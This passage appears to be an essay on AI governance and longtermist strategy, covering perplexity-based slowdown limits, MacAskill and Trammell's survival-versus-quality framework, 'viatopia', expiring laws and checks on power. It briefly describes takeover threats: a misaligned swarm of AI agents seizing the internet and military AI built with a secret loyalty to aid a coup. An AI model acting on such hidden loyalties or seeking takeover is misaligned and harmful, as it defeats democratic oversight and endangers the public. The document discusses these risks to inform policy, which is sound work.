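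Inspectors could also measure the model itself. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies would not push their models past the agreed score until they could understand and monitor them well enough. An inspector could run such a test on text of her own choosing without learning how the company built the model, but she would need to know that it was the company's best. Pachocki also concedes that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score, so companies could keep to the limit and still compete on capability.

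Time may be the largest difference between the missile treaty and an AI slowdown. Treaty negotiations began in 1981 and took six years, during which the missiles stayed much the same. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two.

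## What should be fixed early and what left open

Amodei hopes that slowing down would gain a year or two. The best use of that time depends on which landscape people think they are in.

If the good future is a basin, the task is to get into it, and effort does the most good near the edge. In the second toy equation, the good state is 0 and the ridges are at −0.1 and 0.1. Pushing a civilization from 0.11 to 0.09 moves it across a ridge, so it ends at 0 instead of 1. A push of the same size from 0.05 to 0.03 hardly matters, because the civilization was already going to reach 0. A push from 0.5 to 0.48 is wasted, because the civilization still ends at 1.

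If the good future is unstable, no single intervention can secure it. People must either keep correcting course or build safeguards that make it stable, such as constitutional checks on power. Widening the middle basin so that it ends at 0.12, for example, saves the civilization at 0.11 without moving it, because that civilization is then inside the basin.

Outcomes may also form a slope, ranging gradually from worse to better, with no point at which a society gets stuck. In that case the best policy is steady improvement, since people can correct mistakes later. This may be true of some problems and not others. Extinction is permanent, whereas a society can gradually improve its schools. It is harder to classify questions such as who may own AI systems or distant stars, because nobody knows how long a bad answer would last.

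### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, writing for Forethought, treat the expected value of the future as a product:

expected value = S × F

S is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F is the average value of the future if people get through, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A takeover by AI with empty goals counts as a failure to survive, even if some people live through it.

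MacAskill puts S above 80% and F below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future is worth 0.08. Perfect survival would add 0.02, while perfect quality would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The ratio depends heavily on the starting figures:

| Chance of survival (S) | Quality if people survive (F) | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
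|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The last two rows use a 90% chance of catastrophe, which is close to what MIRI's leaders expect without drastic government action. Anyone who agrees with them, and thinks survivors would do fairly well, should care much more about survival.

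Survival may also be worth less than the product implies. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. This example assumes that dangerous worlds also have poor prospects in other ways, but they might not. If modest hardware can support very powerful AI, a takeover is more likely, but a civilization that avoids one can also do more with its resources.

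### Whether quality is harder to improve

The comparison measures how much there is to gain, not how hard the gains are to achieve. At a ratio of 36, a year of work on quality does more good than a year of work on survival only if the share of the quality gap it closes is more than 1/36 of the share of the survival gap that the year on survival would close. MacAskill and Trammell concede that if their case fails, it is probably because quality is too hard to improve.

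People already want to survive, so campaigners against catastrophic risks need only convince them that the danger is real. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about having good rules for other galaxies, and people who profit from owning AI systems may oppose giving them rights.

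An organization acting alone also has fewer ways to work on quality. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, but AI rights and space settlement need laws, often international ones. The work may also come too late, since it could take many years to become a field, as AI safety did.

Forethought guesses that quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these ranges would put the ratio of 36 anywhere from 3.6 to 360, which still favours quality. MacAskill and Trammell claim only that the two problems deserve at least roughly similar priority, which is sensible given how little they know about either factor.

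Their best reply to the pessimists is that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago. There was almost nowhere to work on it and little to fund, and both of them were sceptical. Now dozens of organizations do this work. This shows that money and talent can build a field, but it is much weaker evidence that the field has made a takeover less likely.

### The long reflection

People can try to improve the quality of the future without knowing what the best future is, by aiming for a good place to stop and think. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes a strategy in three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then enters the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best, and they try to achieve that future only after this period ends.

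The order matters because reflection takes time, and risk accumulates while it goes on. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years of debate. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a very low annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if it never falls. Security in Ord's sense therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking.

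Some readers of the book wondered why people would need a long reflection once they had an aligned superintelligence to consult. MacAskill, who promoted the idea alongside Ord, now partly agrees. With so much machine thinking available, the reflection might not take long in calendar time. But people would still have to judge for themselves how much weight to give the AI's conclusions, so they would have to decide when the thinking was finished.

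### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents MacAskill's broader version of the idea. A viatopia (“by way of this place”) is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one candidate. MacAskill compares people today to adventurers lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

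MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, and later generations usually find the design appalling. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks fixing problems one by one is not enough during the transition to superintelligence, because many huge problems will arrive together and people will need some way to choose between them.

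MacAskill's list of features, which he calls provisional, starts from John Rawls's "primary goods", the things a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society has similar all-purpose goods, including wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid wars. He adds that for a society to steer well, many futures should stay possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. Nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily.

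In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He expects futures in which humanity survives to average less than 10% of the best feasible value, so reaching viatopia would improve on that average more than fivefold.

A society with a 55% chance of a perfect future and a 45% chance of ruin would also meet the threshold. MacAskill's list rules it out by requiring very little risk of catastrophe, so the list is a better guide than the definition.

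A viatopia needs to keep a society stable for a while without locking it in permanently. Waiting there is risky, because the society could lose everything before it chooses its future. Suppose it could choose now and expect 40% of the best feasible value, or reflect for a century and expect 60% if it avoids that loss. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything during that century is below one third.

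In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill's main example of how to leave things open is the convention that wrote the US Constitution. The delegates fixed a process for making decisions and left many of the decisions to later generations. MacAskill would also spread power widely, because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral view, and a ruler without equals stops hearing the objections that might correct it.

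For the same reason, he would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than one country. Any one democracy might turn authoritarian, but it is unlikely that every member of a coalition would. If each of four democracies had a 20% chance of turning authoritarian, and the risks were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be only 0.16%. The true figure would be higher, because all four governments would face the same temptation from AI.

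### Whether people could recognize a viatopia

Several readers doubted that choosing a good waystation is any easier than designing a utopia. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing the ideal society should be better at describing the right waystation. The analogy with high ground is a partial answer, since people with different destinations can agree that they want to see further. But the goods on the list can conflict. Faster science makes a society richer but may also make catastrophe easier, and locking in a fair process removes some of the options it was meant to protect.

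Wei Dai's objection, in the same discussion of MacAskill's essay, is harder to answer. He argues that people disagree so strongly about which arguments are better that "better arguments should win" doesn't tell them what to build. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that they adopt moral views partly to gain status but would lose status by admitting it. The only solution he sees is a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

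If he is right, a society can't set up good deliberation the way it sets up a voting system. It could still remove some obvious obstacles, such as censorship or AI advisers that flatter their users, without agreeing on what perfect reasoning looks like.

Another reader, Simon, suggested that markets might already be the process MacAskill wants. Governments would prevent monopolies, tax harmful side effects and otherwise let the future emerge. Ord replied that the theorems behind this hope guarantee less than people think. Free markets reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, but a world in which one person is enormously rich and eight billion are miserable can meet that condition. Getting from there to a good outcome may take radical redistribution. Simon accepted this, and thought that existing tax and transfer systems might grow enough to provide it.

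Tristan Katz objected to offering a positive vision at all, because it might distract people from the need to delay a very dangerous technology. The two aims are more compatible than he fears, since a viatopian would also want more time before superintelligence.

### What to settle before the balance of power shifts

Keeping options open is compatible with making some decisions early. Some choices get harder to make every year because the people who benefit from the present arrangement gain the power to defend it.

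Voting shows how flawed rules can persist. Researchers have known for decades that letting each voter name one candidate, and electing whoever gets the most votes, is a poor way to find out what people want. Almost no major institution has adopted the methods they recommend. Forethought explains that a new voting system changes who holds power, so the people in power have reason to resist it. New institutions for governing AI should therefore start with good rules, because they may never get a chance to change them.

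Checks on power should also be fixed early. AI could help a small group take over a democracy if the army's AI systems obeyed one leader, if someone had built a secret loyalty into them, or if only that group could use the best AI for strategy and hacking. Governments could require military AI to refuse to help with a coup, buy it from several suppliers, and let more than one branch of government inspect it. Legislators could easily drop these safeguards from a draft law, and adding them after a coup would be much harder.

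Bans on the worst acts are the easiest rules to justify fixing early. Hardly any moral view requires the freedom to torture digital minds, so a ban would rule out little of value however the later debate turns out. It could also prevent a large loss. In draft work, MacAskill gives suffering four to ten times as much weight as happiness, so using 1% of resources to create suffering would cancel the good done with another 4% to 10%.

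Rights for AI systems are much harder, because delay also affects the outcome. While people debate, companies will grow used to owning AI systems and may train them not to ask for anything else. But MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so if AI systems get the vote too early, human voters may soon be too few to take it back. A society could avoid part of this problem by adopting rules against cruelty now, since they don't give anyone a vote, and leaving property and political rights for later.

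### Laws that expire

For questions that nobody can answer yet, MacAskill suggests laws that end on a set date unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted this for all laws. He told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

The satellite network Intelsat is a more recent example. Its founders created it under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The permanent agreements came into force four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary. Countries that fear a permanent disadvantage might also accept a joint AI project if its first terms were temporary.

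Expiry dates also weaken the laws people most want to keep. Jefferson's rule would have ended the Bill of Rights in 1810 unless Americans had passed it again. If a protection has a 95% chance of renewal every 19 years, it has about a 60% chance of lasting 190 years. The people it restrains can end it by blocking a renewal, without having to win an argument for repeal. So expiry dates suit uncertain rules about AI ownership better than they suit a ban on torture or on seizing power.

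The expiry date may be hard to set, because 20 years during an explosion in AI capabilities could bring more change than the previous thousand. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a law set to last for 20 years' worth of computing at today's rate would expire after about four years.

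Temporary laws should forbid acts that can't be undone, because the effects of those acts can outlast the law. If a 20-year licence to settle other star systems expires, the probes already launched will keep flying, whereas a 20-year ban leaves the next generation free to choose. MacAskill proposes that new space laws include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people care about the subject yet, so such a clause might meet little opposition. Rules on using resources in space could also be written to take effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of the Earth's.

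### Problems that research alone can't solve

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that the more gradual AI progress is, the more people should worry about instability and bad attractor states relative to alignment failures. A slow transition gives engineers time to fix faulty systems, but competition and concentrated power can still lead to a terrible outcome for society.

Yet he thought the larger problem might be the less tractable one. Enough research would probably make AI safe, though the amount needed may be very large. Avoiding certain bad attractors might require stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and people may be unable to create them, however clever they are. It could then make sense for researchers to concentrate on a sudden AI takeover even if they consider it fairly unlikely. For example, if a bad attractor is four times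 as likely as a takeover, but a year of work removes ten times as large a share of the takeover risk, work on takeover still does two and a half times as much good.

Garfinkel was uncomfortable with this conclusion and mainly wanted more study of which problems people can influence. His argument is strongest for arms races and space settlement, where one state that refuses to cooperate can undo the others' efforts. The lack of any binding agreement between AI rivals in 2026 supports his pessimism. His argument is weaker for coups, because a single country can put safeguards in its own army. It also depends on alignment being solvable with enough hard work, and MIRI thinks that could take generations.

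### Improving the region people already know

The other challenge is to the habit of aiming far ahead. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where height stands for how good a society is. The nearest peak may lie in the opposite direction from the highest one. People then face what Gaus calls "the Choice", between a nearby improvement and a long march towards the ideal. He thinks people understand societies like their own much better than very different ones, so they are probably wrong about where the highest peak is.

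Suppose society stands at 40, a nearby peak at 55 and the ideal at 100, but the way to the ideal crosses a valley at 20 where society might get stuck. Heading for the ideal is better than settling for the nearby peak only if the chance of arriving is above about 44%. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's analysis of agreement and trade, the odds of reaching a near-best future look worse than that, so one reader of their essays would rather improve society as it is than aim for a near-best future.

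Moorhouse agrees that the island image is misleading in some ways, since life aboard the ship matters too, and the route may as well. He doesn't recommend doing whatever gives the best chance of a great future. Handing all power to one ruler and hoping they are wise might give the best chance, but he would understand anyone who rejected that gamble even if it had the highest expected value. He uses great futures as a rough guide to which actions are worth taking, and hopes these will usually also be the actions that bring steady improvement. Preventing extreme concentrations of power, for example, serves both aims.

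The two approaches differ most clearly over how fast AI should advance. Someone who fixes the most urgent problems first has a strong reason to speed it up, because it might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. Someone heading for viatopia may want to slow it down until people have better ways to deliberate and keep agreements. A delay would almost certainly lead to more deaths, and the value of the wisdom gained is a guess. Slowing down is better only if decisions made in those years would be very hard to reverse.
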